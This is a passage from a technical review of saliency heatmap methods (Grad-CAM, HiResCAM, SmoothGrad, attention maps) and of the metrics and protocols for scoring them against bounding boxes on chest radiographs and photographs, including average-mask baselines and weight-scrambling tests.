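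To reflect the receptive field, Kim and colleagues proposed enlarging the map by spreading each cell's value over the image as a bell curve of the measured width. They combined this with cell-by-cell gradients, which the next part explains. To test the maps, they dimmed each photograph according to its heatmap and measured how much the network's confidence fell. The average drop was 21.9% with their maps and 46.6% with Grad-CAM.

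But their maps were also wider, and a wide map hides less of the photograph. When they kept exactly half of the pixels for every method, the drops were 39.9% and 47.9%, so most of the first advantage seems to have come from width. The smaller advantage that remained suggests that some of the blur is accurate, because each cell draws on a wide area that a crisp overlay would not show.

### What averaging the gradients does

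Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients. For example, a network might have one feature map with two cells, both with the value 4. If their gradients are 1 and −0.5, the first cell raises the class score and the second lowers it. The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives each cell 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the heatmap shows them as equally important.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

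$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the example it gives (4, −2). After the software sets negative values to zero, only the first cell remains.

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is exact for one family of networks. In these networks, the last feature maps feed directly into one linear layer, which has a separate weight for every cell of every map:

$$y^c = b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_{kij}\, A^k_{ij}$$

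The gradient for each cell is its weight $w^c_{kij}$. HiResCAM's value at a position is therefore the sum of the products of weights and activations that the network adds up there, and the sum of all the map's values plus the bias equals the class score. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights in each channel with their average, which generally breaks this equality.

The guarantee holds only if the developer applies HiResCAM to the last convolutional layer and only one linear layer follows it. It also covers only the cells of the grid. The pixels that influence each cell depend on its receptive field.

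Many networks, including the standard versions of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, pool each feature map to its mean before the linear layer. Every cell of a map then has the same gradient, $w^c_k / Z$, so Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients changes nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap. Gradient averaging therefore can't be what blurs a heatmap from one of these networks.

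With other kinds of pooling, heatmaps can again highlight cells that did not affect the score. With maximum pooling, the four-cell network had a class score of 4 and a CAM of (6, −2, 0, 2). HiResCAM gives (6, −2, 0, 0), which adds up to the score. CAM and Grad-CAM both highlight the bottom right cell, which had no effect because the first feature map's maximum was at the top left. Wang and colleagues used CAM's weights with a pooling rule close to the maximum, so their heatmaps could include cells that barely affected the prediction.

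Draelos and Carin tested how much averaging matters in practice by applying Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to photographs, using versions of two standard networks that they built without mean pooling. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of heatmaps and more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger in 16 of 20 object classes, and smoother or rounder in all 20. In the researchers' chest CT examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall for findings in the lung, while HiResCAM highlighted the lung.

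The extra spread did not hurt localisation on the photographs. In one network, the average IoU with the outlined object was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM expands the highlight beyond what the network used and so happens to cover more of the object. A blurred map can therefore score higher on localisation while being less faithful to the network.

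### Heat in a part of the image that the network could not use

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tested faithfulness with a network that had a known blind area. The researchers modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells, then fixed all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer at zero. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, therefore could not affect the prediction.

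The team trained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It still classified images well, with the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block.

They then made two sets of 100 test images, one by splicing photographs together and the other with an image generator. Each image has an animal in the usable part and another of the same species in the blind strip. A faithful heatmap should leave the strip blank. They divided the heatmap's strength inside the strip by its strength over the whole image, measuring strength as the square root of the summed squares. The table shows the average ratios, multiplied by 100. A completely even heatmap would score 49.

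| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The seven methods that failed compute their weights in different ways, but each applies a single weight to a whole feature map. If a filter responds to fur and fur in the upper part of the image raises the score, the weight is positive, so the heatmap also highlights fur in the blind strip. HiResCAM left the strip blank because the gradients there are zero. It did so even though Draelos and Carin's proof does not cover this network, which had three layers after its feature maps.

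Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simple network with random starting weights and half of its feature map blocked. With more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive in the blocked half wherever the image isn't black. The proof doesn't cover training, so they needed the experiment too.

HiResCAM made the opposite error, leaving the bottom 61% of the image blank when only 24% was unusable. The other 37% lay under blocked cells but could still affect the prediction through cells higher up, whose receptive fields included it. No method in the test correctly marked the boundary of the unusable area.

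The result applies to networks that can treat the same feature differently in different places. A classifier that ends in mean pooling and one linear layer gives every cell of a feature map the same weight, so nobody could block part of the final grid this way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues left ResNet-like networks to future work.

### Why input-gradient maps are speckled

Input-gradient maps have one value per pixel, so the coarse grid doesn't affect them, but neighbouring pixels often get very different values. Draelos and Carin compare the result to white noise and say it prevents the maps from distinguishing between classes in practice.

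Much of the speckle comes from ReLU, a function that most convolutional networks apply after their filters. It keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. As a pixel gets slightly brighter, some filters switch on or off, and each switch abruptly changes the gradient of the class score. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the gradient can change erratically between two images that look identical to a person and that the model classifies the same way.

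A score with one input shows why tiny irregularities have such a large effect. Let

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\,\cos(1000x)$$

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but its steepest slope is its height multiplied by its frequency, so the gradient swings between −9 and 11 around the true trend of 1. In an image, each pixel can be at a different point on its own ripple, which fills the map with bright and dark dots.

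Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, asked whether this speckle is really noise. They trained otherwise identical networks with ReLU or with versions of it whose sharp corner was rounded to different degrees. They measured how fine-grained each map was by its average spatial frequency. On photographs of ten kinds of object, this was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with a strongly rounded version, in the paper's units. The same type of map became much smoother when only the network changed, so at least part of the speckle reflects the network's real sensitivity to fine detail.

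### What smoothing changes

The usual treatment for speckle is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the image many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

$$\bar g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* recommends about 50 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 5% to 20% of the pixel range. In the one-input example, a standard deviation of only 0.003 is enough to make the trend visible, because the gradient averaged over many copies stays between 0.89 and 1.11.

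However, a map smoothed with SmoothGrad describes a different model from the one being explained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that, with enough noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a model whose score is the original score averaged over noisy versions of that image. Adding more noise makes the map more stable but less specific to the original image. If the classifier depends on a thin line or a fine texture, the smoothed map may not show it.

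Some software averages the absolute values of the gradients instead. If a pixel's gradient is 10 in half of the noisy copies and −10 in the other half, the ordinary average is 0 and the average of the absolute values is 10. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this version isn't the gradient of any smoothed model, so the heatmap is harder to interpret. A pixel can also matter a great deal but have a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off at the pixel's current value.

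Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how much each method's heatmap differs from the plain gradient map by comparing their average spatial frequencies. On a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, the difference was 0.017 for SmoothGrad and 0.130 for Grad-CAM, the largest of the methods they tried. They interpret this difference as a loss of faithfulness. That seems too strong for Grad-CAM, because any map built on a 7 by 7 grid will differ in texture from a map with one value per pixel, whether or not it highlights the right region.

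Developers can also train the network differently, as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) does by smoothing feature maps during training.

### Attention maps

A vision transformer often uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which divide a 224-pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid. On the 35 cm chest, each patch is 2.5 cm wide, half the width of ResNet-50's cells. The 2 cm nodule's box still has only about two thirds of the area of a patch.

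Attention can pass information between distant patches, so the values stored for a patch are also less closely tied to its location than in a convolutional network. The values for a patch over the left lung, for example, may contain information from the right lung. Eshghi and colleagues point out that a patch can also get a high attention weight without having much effect on the final decision.

Attention maps have a kind of speckle too. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) cites Darcet and colleagues, who found artefacts in the attention maps of several vision transformers. They removed the artefacts by adding "register tokens", extra slots that don't correspond to any patch, where the network can store information.

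Chung and colleagues found that attention maps generally explained predictions better than Grad-CAM but worse than methods designed for transformers. Eshghi and colleagues describe one such method, which works backwards from the class score and assigns each patch a share of it, using both the attention weights and the connections that bypass them. This method requires access to the model's internals.

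### What finer grids gain and lose

Taking the heatmap from an earlier layer of a convolutional network can reduce blur, because earlier layers have finer grids. But their features are less specific to a disease, and their gradients are noisier. Eshghi and colleagues warn that higher resolution can amplify noise if the map isn't closely tied to the target class.

SVD-Fusion CAM, the 2026 method by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, combines heatmaps from two layers. For the brain scans, they used the final grid of 8 by 8 cells and an earlier one of 30 by 30. At each layer, the method arranges the gradients in a table with one row per cell and one column per feature map. It keeps only the few strongest patterns, then multiplies the result by the feature maps cell by cell, as HiResCAM does. It then enlarges the two heatmaps and averages them.

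| Method | Grid | Hit rate, all tumours | Hit rate, pituitary tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8 by 8 | 19.9% | 1.3% |
| HiResCAM | 8 by 8 | 25.4% | 5.7% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 8 by 8 | 25.8% | 7.3% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 8 by 8 and 30 by 30 | 43.3% | 27.7% |

(Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ here because the team took the feature maps from before a further non-linear step.)

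Almost all of the improvement over HiResCAM came from the finer grid, on which an average pituitary tumour covers 12.7 cells instead of 0.9. The heatmap's peak still missed nearly three in four of these tumours. The finer grid helped only when combined with cell-by-cell weights. Adding it to a method that uses one weight per feature map lowered the overall hit rate from 20.5% to 18.7%.

Adding the finer grid also made some results worse. On photographs, where the objects filled 44% of the image on average, the IoU fell from 29.0% to 26.1%. On the brain scans, the finer map scored worse on a faithfulness test that removes the brightest pixels first and checks how quickly the class score falls. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute this to the test, because removing scattered pixels damages a scan less than removing one solid region. That may be right, but a less faithful map would also score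 worse.

PCG-CAM, a 2025 method in the same comparison, also looks for the dominant pattern in the gradients, but reduces it to one weight per feature map and stays on the 8 by 8 grid. Its overall hit rate was 24.6%, slightly below HiResCAM's.

Among the existing methods, LayerCAM had the highest hit rate, 30.7%. It is designed to combine early and late layers, although the comparison used only the last one. The team then replaced the classifier's final weights with random numbers, so that it could no longer recognise tumours. The correlation between the old and new heatmaps was 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.28 for SVD-Fusion CAM, but 0.92 for LayerCAM. LayerCAM's heatmaps thus depended mostly on the structure of the scan, and hardly at all on what the final layer had learned about tumours.

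## How is a heatmap scored against a bounding box?

A heatmap has a value for every pixel, whereas a bounding box has only four edges. To compare them, researchers either turn the heatmap into a box or score its pixels directly. The choices they make in doing so can change the score several-fold for the same model.

### From heatmap to box

Researchers usually start by normalising the heatmap, because the range of values differs greatly between images. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

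$$\tilde s_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \min s}{\max s - \min s}$$

A single bright spot can therefore lower the normalised values in the rest of the heatmap. Suppose a lesion has the value 6 and healthy tissue has the value 1. After normalisation, the lesion's value is 1, but it drops to 0.5 if a hospital's marker in the corner has the value 11.

The next step is to keep only the pixels at or above a threshold $\tau$. With a threshold of 0.6, the lesion would disappear from the map that has the marker. There is no standard threshold. It was 0.4 for *LMeRAN*, a classifier for chest radiographs. *A Weakly Supervised Adaptive DenseNet for Classifying Thoracic Diseases and Identifying Abnormalities* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2018) used 0.8 for enlarged hearts and 0.9 for all other findings, because these values gave the best results. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta,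 Gui and colleagues, 2022) used Otsu's method, which needs no boxes and looks for the threshold that best separates a map's bright pixels from its dark ones.

Software then groups the remaining pixels into connected regions and draws the smallest rectangle that fits around each. Some researchers keep only the largest region. That suits a photograph of one object, but when pneumonia affects both lungs, it discards the region in one of them. Wang and colleagues kept all the regions, applied two thresholds to each map (60 and 180 on a scale from 0 to 255), and usually got one to three boxes.

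### Measuring the overlap

If $P$ is the predicted box and $G$ is the reference box, the two usual measures are

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}, \qquad \text{IoBB} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|}$$

where the bars stand for area. Whereas IoU divides the shared area by everything the two boxes cover, IoBB is the share of the predicted box that lies inside the reference.

A reference box of 100 by 100 pixels has an area of 10,000 pixels. A predicted box of 200 by 200 pixels that contains it has an area of 40,000, so its IoU and IoBB are both 10,000 / 40,000 = 0.25. A predicted box of 20 by 20 pixels inside the reference box has an area of only 400, so its IoU is 400 / 10,000 = 0.04, but its IoBB is 400 / 400 = 1.

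IoU is low for boxes that are too large, too small or in the wrong place, but the number alone doesn't distinguish between these errors. IoBB doesn't measure how much of the finding the box misses. It is never lower than IoU, because the union includes the whole predicted box.

Researchers usually count a box as correct if its IoU reaches 0.5. Even a box of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width.

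MaxBoxAcc, which Choe and colleagues introduced, is the share of images with a correct box at the best possible heatmap threshold:

$$\text{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta) = \max_\tau \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{IoU}(P_n(\tau), G_n) \geq \delta\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $P_n(\tau)$ is the box around the largest region in image $n$, and $\delta$ is 0.5. The same threshold $\tau$ applies to every image. Taking the maximum prevents a poorly chosen threshold from putting one method at a disadvantage, but the score only records whether each box passes or fails, so an IoU of 0.49 counts the same as a complete miss.

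The second version, MaxBoxAccV2, averages the results for $\delta$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so a box with an IoU of 0.6 passes at the first two thresholds and fails at the third. It also compares the boxes around all regions with all the reference boxes and uses the best match. This makes it better suited to disease in several places, but one good match is still enough, so it doesn't penalise a map for missing the other lesions or adding false boxes.

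### Scoring the pixels directly

The hit rate depends only on whether the heatmap's highest point lies inside the reference region, so it needs neither a threshold nor a predicted box. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it as the "pointing game". The researchers extended each reference region by 15 pixels to make the comparison fairer to CAM, whose heatmaps were only 7 cells across on their shorter side.

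The hit rate depends only on the heatmap's peak, so it can give a very different result from IoU. In one of Saporta and colleagues' examples, a heatmap for fluid around the lung scored a hit with an IoU of only 0.078. In another, a radiologist's outline had an IoU of 0.682 with the reference, but the accompanying point fell outside the reference and counted as a miss.

Relevance mass accuracy, from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), adds up the heatmap's values inside the reference region and divides them by the total over the whole image:

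$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in G} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}}$$

It is high when little of the heat lies outside the region, but it ignores how much of the region the heat covers.

Pixel-level average precision treats every pixel as a separate prediction. At each threshold, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the reference region, and recall is the share of the region that the heatmap highlights. Going from the highest threshold to the lowest, average precision adds up the precision values, weighted by the increase in recall:

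$$\text{AP} = \sum_l \text{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\text{Rec}(\tau_l) - \text{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

A perfect score requires every pixel in the region to have a higher value than every pixel outside it. Only the order of the values matters. A random map scores roughly the fraction of the image that the region covers. A score of 0.2 would therefore be poor for an enlarged heart that fills a fifth of the radiograph, but very good for a nodule that fills a hundredth of it.

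The next table gives these scores for four invented heatmaps of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The reference box is again 100 by 100 pixels, and the threshold for drawing boxes is 0.4.

| Heatmap | IoU | IoBB | Hit | Mass accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block of 200 by 200 pixels around the box | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Block of 20 by 20 pixels inside the box | 0.04 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.05 |
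| Exact block, with 1% of its brightness everywhere else | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 1 |
| Exact block, plus one pixel elsewhere that is twice as bright | 1 | 1 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The two smaller and larger blocks have a marginally brighter centre, and the boxes come from the largest region. Mass accuracy uses the values before normalisation.)

In the third row, a haze too faint to see on a screen halves the mass accuracy because it covers 99% of the image. Normalisation would remove this haze and bring the score back to 1.

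### ChestX-ray8's results

Wang and colleagues adopted IoBB because their boxes were often larger than the radiologist's. They accepted a box if it passed either an IoU or an IoBB test. But IoBB helps with boxes that are too small, and the 200 by 200 example shows that it doesn't help with oversized ones. If both tests use the same threshold, the IoU test is redundant, because any box that passes it also passes the IoBB test.

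The table shows the share of findings located under the either-test rule and under IoU alone, with the average number of false boxes.

| Finding | IoBB threshold 0.1 | IoBB threshold 0.5 | IoU alone, threshold 0.5 | False boxes at IoBB 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 99.3% | 87.7% | 17.8% | 0.56 |
| Infiltration | 78.9% | 42.3% | 6.5% | 0.66 |
| Pneumonia | 75.0% | 38.3% | 3.3% | 1.01 |
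| Effusion | 71.2% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.93 |
| Atelectasis | 72.8% | 28.3% | 5.0% | 1.02 |
| Pneumothorax | 45.9% | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.53 |
| Mass | 43.5% | 14.1% | 1.2% | 0.69 |
| Nodule | 16.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.62 |

For cardiomegaly, accuracy is 88% at an IoBB threshold of 0.5 and 68% at 0.9, but only 18% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. If at least 90% of a box lies inside the reference but its IoU is below 0.5, the box must have less than 60% of the reference's area. Many of the heart boxes were therefore too small, probably because the higher heatmap threshold keeps only the hottest part of each map.

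Nodules have the opposite problem, with predicted boxes that seem too large. IoU and IoBB give almost the same accuracy, as they would if most of these boxes surrounded the nodule. Relaxing the threshold to 0.25 raises accuracy to only 5%, even though Wang and colleagues describe that threshold as allowing boxes twice as wide and twice as high as the radiologist's.

These percentages come from fewer boxes than the 200 per finding that Wang and colleagues describe. Zhou, Li and Wang count 983 boxes on 880 images, which fits the results much better. The nodule accuracy of 1.26%, for example, matches one box in 79 but no whole number of boxes out of 200. The fall in accuracy from 16% to 1% therefore means that the number of correctly located nodules fell from 13 to one.

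The average number of false nodule boxes was 0.60 at an IoBB threshold of 0.1 and 0.62 at 0.5. These averages probably cover all 984 annotated cases, including those with other diseases, because the published figures correspond to whole numbers of boxes divided by 984. If so, there were 595 false nodule boxes and 13 correct ones at the 0.1 threshold. Some of the false boxes may have marked real disease, because the radiologist boxed only the instances the team had selected.

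### Tuning on the boxes

Many researchers choose the heatmap threshold using the same boxes they use for the final score. Hermoza, Maicas and colleagues (2020), in *Region Proposals for Saliency Map Refinement for Weakly-supervised Disease Localisation and Classification*, did this separately for each disease in ChestX-ray14, and say they were following other work in the field. MaxBoxAcc has the same weakness, since it uses the threshold that scores best on the test images. With only 79 nodules, a threshold can easily fit the peculiarities of a few images.

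*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) used photographs to measure the effect of such choices. The table shows CAM's box accuracy on photographs of birds.

| How the team chose the model and threshold | Box accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the help of the test boxes | 70.4% |
| With boxes on separate validation images | 69.2% |
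| With automatic boxes from CLIP on the validation images | 68.0% |
| Model chosen by classification accuracy, without validation boxes | 29.4% |

Tuning on the test boxes added only about one percentage point here. Having any boxes to tune on mattered far more, because localisation peaked early in training and then declined while classification kept improving. Someone who has only image-level labels and stops training when classification is best can get much worse heatmaps than the published scores suggest.

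CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet, automatically produced boxes for photographs that were inexact but good enough for tuning. It may be much less useful for finding a faint pneumothorax, so in medicine a few real boxes on separate images would be safer.

Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons between methods. Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same separate set of images with marked locations, and found that five methods published after CAM made no major improvement on it.

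### Which images count

For their main results, Saporta and colleagues scored heatmaps only on true positives, where the disease was present and the model had detected it. Their benchmark radiologists knew which findings were present, so including the model's missed diagnoses would have disadvantaged the heatmaps. This is a fair way to compare localisation, but it leaves out false positives, where a convincing heatmap could mislead a doctor. They reported the mean IoU for the full dataset separately.

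The choice of which cases to include can reverse a ranking. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) tested MedicalPatchNet, a classifier that scores 64 patches of a radiograph independently and averages the results. On true positives alone, its mean IoU was 0.168, compared with 0.238 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on a standard network. The team then added false positives, where the heatmap highlighted something although the disease was absent, and false negatives, where it highlighted nothing although the disease was present, counting both as an IoU of zero. MedicalPatchNet's mean fell to 0.069 and Grad-CAM++'s to 0.054, which put MedicalPatchNet ahead.

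Wienholt and colleagues consider the combined figure more relevant to clinical use, but it mixes the ability to outline a disease with the ability to leave the map blank when there is none. They reported both figures, which keeps the two abilities separate.

Results also depend on how researchers divide the images into training and test sets. ChestX-ray14 has an official split, but some teams split the images at random instead. Hermoza and colleagues point out that this can put images of the same patient in both sets. They cite a comparison in which the average classification AUC was more than 10% lower on the official split than on random splits. Some teams also trained on some of the bounding boxes, so their localisation scores aren't comparable with those of weakly supervised models.

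### Errors in the reference boxes

The boxes can be wrong. In ChestX-ray14, Zhou, Li and Wang found a box for an effusion that included part of the shoulder, boxes for pneumonia on one lung when both were affected, and images where only one of several nodules had a box. They asked a radiologist to redraw the boxes in 80 ambiguous cases, then scored the same model again. The table gives the share of findings with an IoU of at least 0.5.

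| Finding | Original boxes | After redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 1.3% | 22.9% |
| Nodule | 0.0% | 13.9% |
| Pneumonia | 14.2% | 20.9% |
| Enlarged heart | 78.1% | 78.1% |

The improvement is probably overstated. With the new boxes, about 14% of nodules pass at every IoU threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, so in those cases the model's boxes must fit the redrawn ones closely. Such a close fit would be surprising from a 14-by-14 heatmap whose cells are larger than many nodules, but less so if the radiologist had seen the model's boxes while drawing. The radiologist also revisited only the ambiguous cases, so any errors elsewhere that raised the model's score remained. It would be fairer to have someone redraw the boxes for a random sample without seeing the heatmaps.

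Careful radiologists also disagree about location. For *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, several radiologists drew a box around the heart and lungs on the same radiographs. The average IoU between their boxes was 0.92, even though these organs are large and easy to see. The edges of disease can be much less distinct. Wienholt and colleagues cite Saporta and colleagues' human benchmark, in which a radiologist's chosen point fell inside the reference outline in 97% of enlarged hearts but only 51% of consolidations (areas where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces). A heatmap hit rate of 50% is therefore poor for an enlarged heart but close to human agreement for consolidation.

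### Disease that no box fits

Some diseases, such as diabetic retinopathy, consist of many small lesions. Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessel walls. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* reports that, in one collection of eye photographs, images with microaneurysms had a median of 8.5 separate marked regions. One box around all of them would contain mostly healthy retina, and a heatmap could score a hit by highlighting only one lesion.

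The researchers instead used outlines of the lesions and a score called AUC-Judd. This is the probability that a randomly chosen lesion pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen pixel outside the lesions, so a random map scores 0.5. They left out the black border around the retina because including it would make the task too easy. Suppose the border makes up half of the non-lesion pixels and always has the lowest values. A map that is random within the retina would then score 0.75, because a lesion pixel would always have a higher value than a border pixel and would have a higher value than any other non-lesion pixel half the time.

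### The average-mask baseline

Chest radiographs have a similar layout, with the heart and lungs in roughly the same places, so a map can score well without depending on the individual patient. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, measured how well by averaging all the reference regions from their training and validation images:

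$$\bar T_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} T^{(n)}_{ij}$$

$T^{(n)}_{ij}$ is 1 if the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ lies inside the reference region of image $n$, and 0 otherwise. The average mask shows how often the disease occurs at each position. Arun and colleagues used this same map for every test image and scored it like any other heatmap. Most of the heatmap methods they tested scored no better than the average mask.

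Suppose ten training images are each divided into four cells, and the disease is in the bottom-left cell in six images and the bottom-right cell in four. The average mask is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.4). If new patients follow the same pattern, the mask's peak at the bottom left will be correct 60% of the time. A classifier's hit rate of 65% would then be weak evidence that its heatmaps respond to the individual patient. The same hit rate would be much stronger evidence if the disease could be anywhere and the average mask scored 10%.

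Photographs have a similar problem because people tend to put the subject in the middle. On one collection in the 2016 pointing-game experiments, always pointing at the centre gave a hit rate of 69.5%, compared with 80.8% for CAM. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one other kind of object in the image, the figures were 42.6% and 61.9%. Both scores fell, but CAM's lead grew from 11.3 to 19.3 percentage points.

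The average mask is a baseline that shows how much of a score comes from knowing where a disease usually occurs. It isn't a weakly supervised method, since building it requires marked locations. ChestX-ray8's table has no such baseline, so the 88% for enlarged hearts could be largely due to hearts always being in about the same place.

### What a sound protocol reports

A sound protocol keeps all of a patient's images in the same set, tunes thresholds on separate images and uses the test boxes only for the final score. It reports how many boxes each disease had and how uncertain the results are. Wienholt and colleagues did this for hit rates on a test set of 668 radiographs. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.195, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.5.

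A good evaluation reports more than one score, because a single score may not be enough to show which heatmap is better. Hermoza and colleagues compared two kinds of heatmap for enlarged hearts, one from a classifier and one that combined the classifier's map with proposed disease regions. The combined map had the higher mean IoU, at 0.662 against 0.558. But the classifier's map scored higher on continuous Dice, an overlap score that uses the heatmap's values without a threshold, at 0.737 against 0.500.

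Murtaza and colleagues recommend reporting the mean IoU rather than only the share of boxes that pass a threshold. On the bird photographs, the box accuracy of a newer method, TS-CAM, was about 20 points higher than CAM's (90.2% against 70.4%). Its mean IoU was only 13 points higher (69.8% against 56.7%).

For medical images, these figures should be compared with two others for each disease. The average mask's score shows how well a map can do without using the patient's image, and a second radiologist's score shows how closely experts agree. The same table should include false boxes on images without the disease, because a method that marks every lung will find most pneumonias.

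## How well do heatmaps find disease on real scans?

On chest radiographs, standard heatmaps usually find an enlarged heart but often miss a small lung lesion. They locate disease less accurately than radiologists, and many score no better than a single average mask used for every patient.

### Eight methods against the average mask

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran four tests on eight heatmap methods, and every method failed at least one. They tested how well the maps localise abnormalities, whether a map changes when the network's weights are scrambled, whether a second training run gives the same map, and whether a different network gives the same map. The paper is the journal version of the 2020 preprint that used the average mask as a baseline.

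The team trained InceptionV3, a standard convolutional network, on image-level labels from two collections of chest radiographs. The model classified well, with an AUC of 0.889 for pneumothorax and 0.936 for pneumonia. The test sets contained 246 images with a pneumothorax, which radiologists had outlined, and 601 with pneumonia, which they had marked with boxes.

Three of the eight methods were input gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients averages gradients over a series of images that change gradually from a baseline into the scan, and a smoothed version adds SmoothGrad's noise. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM combines the result with Grad-CAM. XRAI divides the scan into small regions and merges those that contribute most to the prediction.

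The table gives the average precision over pixels. U-Net and RetinaNet are networks that the team trained on the outlines and boxes themselves.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| U-Net or RetinaNet | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that significantly beat the average mask on either disease. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM and the two guided methods did not differ significantly from the mask, and the other four were worse. On pneumonia, all seven of these methods scored below the mask.

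Even XRAI's lead depends on the metric. Measured by pixel-level AUC, XRAI scored 0.890 on pneumonia, only slightly above the average mask's 0.886. XRAI's results also varied greatly between patients. On pneumothorax, the standard deviation of its average precision was 0.240, larger than the mean, so a minority of good maps must have raised the mean.

The gap between the heatmaps and the two networks, U-Net and RetinaNet, mostly shows how much location labels help, since the classifier was trained without them. Arun and colleagues recommend using networks trained with location labels whenever the goal is to locate disease. U-Net's score of 0.404 suggests that outlining a pneumothorax is hard even with those labels.

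### Scrambling the weights

If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, it should change when the network forgets. Arun and colleagues replaced InceptionV3's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the final layer and working back to the first. They then compared each heatmap with the original, using the structural similarity index:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

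Here $\mu$ is a map's mean, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Software usually computes the index in small windows and averages the results. Identical maps score 1. If two maps have the same mean and variance, the index nearly equals their correlation.

The team set a threshold for each method by comparing 50 random pairs of heatmaps from the trained network, with each pair made from two different images. A method passed if its heatmaps after scrambling were less similar to the originals than the paired heatmaps were to each other.

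| Method | Pneumothorax: after scrambling | Pneumothorax: limit | Pneumonia: after scrambling | Pneumonia: limit | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 | Pneumonia only |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 | Pneumonia only |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 | 0.501 | 0.324 | 0.600 | Pneumonia only |
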